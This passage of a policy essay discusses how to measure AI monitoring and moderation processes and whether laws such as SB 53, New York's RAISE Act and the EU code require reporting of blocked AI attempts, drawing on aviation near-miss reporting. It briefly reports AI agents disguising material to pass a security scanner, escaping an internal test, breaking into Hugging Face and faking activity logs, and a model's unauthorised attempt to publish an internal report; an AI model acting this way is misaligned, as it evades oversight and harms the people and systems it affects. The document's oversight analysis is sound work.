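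Planted test cases can show where the process fails. Suppose a company plants 200 harmful conversations. The classifier flags 160, and reviewers open 150 of those and recognise 90 as harmful. The process catches 45% of the planted cases, and most of the misses are conversations that reviewers opened but didn't recognise, so better review would help more than a better classifier. The people who built the classifier shouldn't write the test cases, because they are likely to plant what it already catches.

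The company should also record when each event happened, when it was flagged, when somebody read the flag and when somebody acted. The slowest tenth of responses matters more than the average. An hour's delay may be harmless when a user is talking about something planned for next month, but it is far too long when an agent is deleting files.

Successful appeals can be used to estimate roughly how many bans were wrong. If a company bans 1,000 users, 100 appeal and 30 win, at least 3% of the bans were wrong. If the users who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent, the figure would be 30%. The true rate is probably in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. This method doesn't work for flags that users never hear of, because they can't appeal them.

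Without measurements like these, the periodic threshold reviews that O'Leary promised would be based almost entirely on the cases that reached the news.

### When reports count against people

When people are penalized based on a measure, they have a reason to change what it records. If refused requests count against users, they may stop asking or ask on another service. Reviewers with a quota can meet it by closing cases as harmless, and reviewers who are punished only for misses can protect themselves by escalating everything. It is better to judge reviewers by how they handle planted cases, both harmful and innocent.

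Developers can change what the system refuses. If a regulator ranked companies by their number of refusals, a company could improve its rank by training its model to answer more requests, or to change the subject without openly declining. This would lower the count but might not make users any safer.

Airlines and aviation regulators want to hear about near misses, but the people who know about them are often the ones who made the mistake. Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. They studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because each aim undermines the other. A regulator's voluntary scheme will get few reports if people expect to be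 fined for what they report.

The United States dealt with this by separating the collection of safety reports from the punishment of pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. According to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012), air traffic controllers filed far more reports after they got their own voluntary programme and NASA began to receive copies. NASA's officials also found these reports more candid and detailed.

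In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports, and in 1998 it received half as many as in 1996, according to slides from the authority (Christensen, 2007). Accident investigators also stopped giving it supplementary information. In 2001 parliament voted unanimously to change the law. Reporting became compulsory, but the authorities would neither punish the people who reported nor reveal who they were, as Denmark explained in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that breaking this confidentiality became an offence.

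A drop between two years in one small country could have other causes, but other systems show the same pattern. Dekker and Laursen found that reports rose sharply wherever a system became confidential, and fell steeply or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported. FlightGlobal gives the Netherlands as an example of prosecution discouraging staff from speaking up, citing the case of three air traffic controllers prosecuted by police over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. These are all counts of reports, which measure how willing people are to speak up, not whether flying became safer.

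People can report nearly every incident when they have little to fear from doing so. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA, perhaps partly because nobody gets much blame for hitting a bird. At least ten other sources add to the main reporting system, and air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports and extra details for another 7%. Several parties may likewise know part of what happened when an AI action is blocked, including the developer, the business using the agent and the employee who gave the instruction.

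The comparison works better for staff than for users. A company's servers record a chatbot's refusals whether or not the user reports them. But they don't record why an engineer gave an agent a password it shouldn't have had, or why a reviewer dismissed a flag. The company learns that only if those people are willing to explain, and they are less likely to explain if they could lose their jobs for it.

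### Must a developer report a blocked attempt?

New laws require AI developers to report some incidents to the government, but these laws rarely cover attempts that a safeguard stopped. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | What developers report | Does a blocked attempt count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
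| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Only, perhaps, if the model used deception against its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| EU code | "Serious incidents" | Not alone, but it may belong in another report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Two cover death or injury, one after someone gains unauthorised access to a model and the other after its developer loses control of it. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to an analysis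 for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The fourth kind, which doesn't require any harm, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A failed attempt could qualify, because the wording describes what the model was trying to do. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or specify how much extra risk is material.

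OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised material to get past a security scanner, is a good test of the definition. It told the user what it was doing, so whether it deceived its developer is debatable. But the incident probably wasn't reportable, because copying other systems' solutions is far less harmful than causing 50 deaths.

California's officials have read SB 53 narrowly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exercise. About 700 agents joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.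 If the law doesn't cover a successful break-in with faked logs, it is very unlikely to cover a blocked attempt. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition but different timing. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to conclude that one has occurred has longer to report it. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so a company has less reason to leave a flag unresolved.

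The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can meet a binding duty in the EU's AI Act by following it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

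The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*, also defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A refused request for help with a weapon might qualify, depending on how close the incident must have come to happening. Developers don't have to report near misses individually, but they include data on them in a report about a serious incident if the two seem connected. A developer may also have to update its safety report on a model if a near miss seriously undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

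The code does give developers a reason to keep a log. It warns that information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices, and it commits developers to tracking relevant information beforehand. It suggests privacy-preserving logging as one method. Developers must keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, subject to other EU law, but this doesn't require them to store every refusal for that long.

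None of these systems offers the protection that Danish pilots have. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. But both states can pass reports to other agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is weaker protection than a promise not to punish. Developers therefore have some reason not to report near misses voluntarily.

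*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, leaves open how California should triage incident information, but argues that the state must make sure it receives enough. Judging by the evidence from aviation, a separate confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that can't fine anyone, would probably bring in more information than a wider legal duty alone. The channel would have to be selective, because reporting every refusal would bury the useful reports. A good candidate would be the case in which Claude proposed publishing an internal Anthropic report on a public site and auto mode stopped it. The developer could explain what nearly went wrong, and other companies could check their agents for the same fault, without anyone's private conversation having to leave the company.
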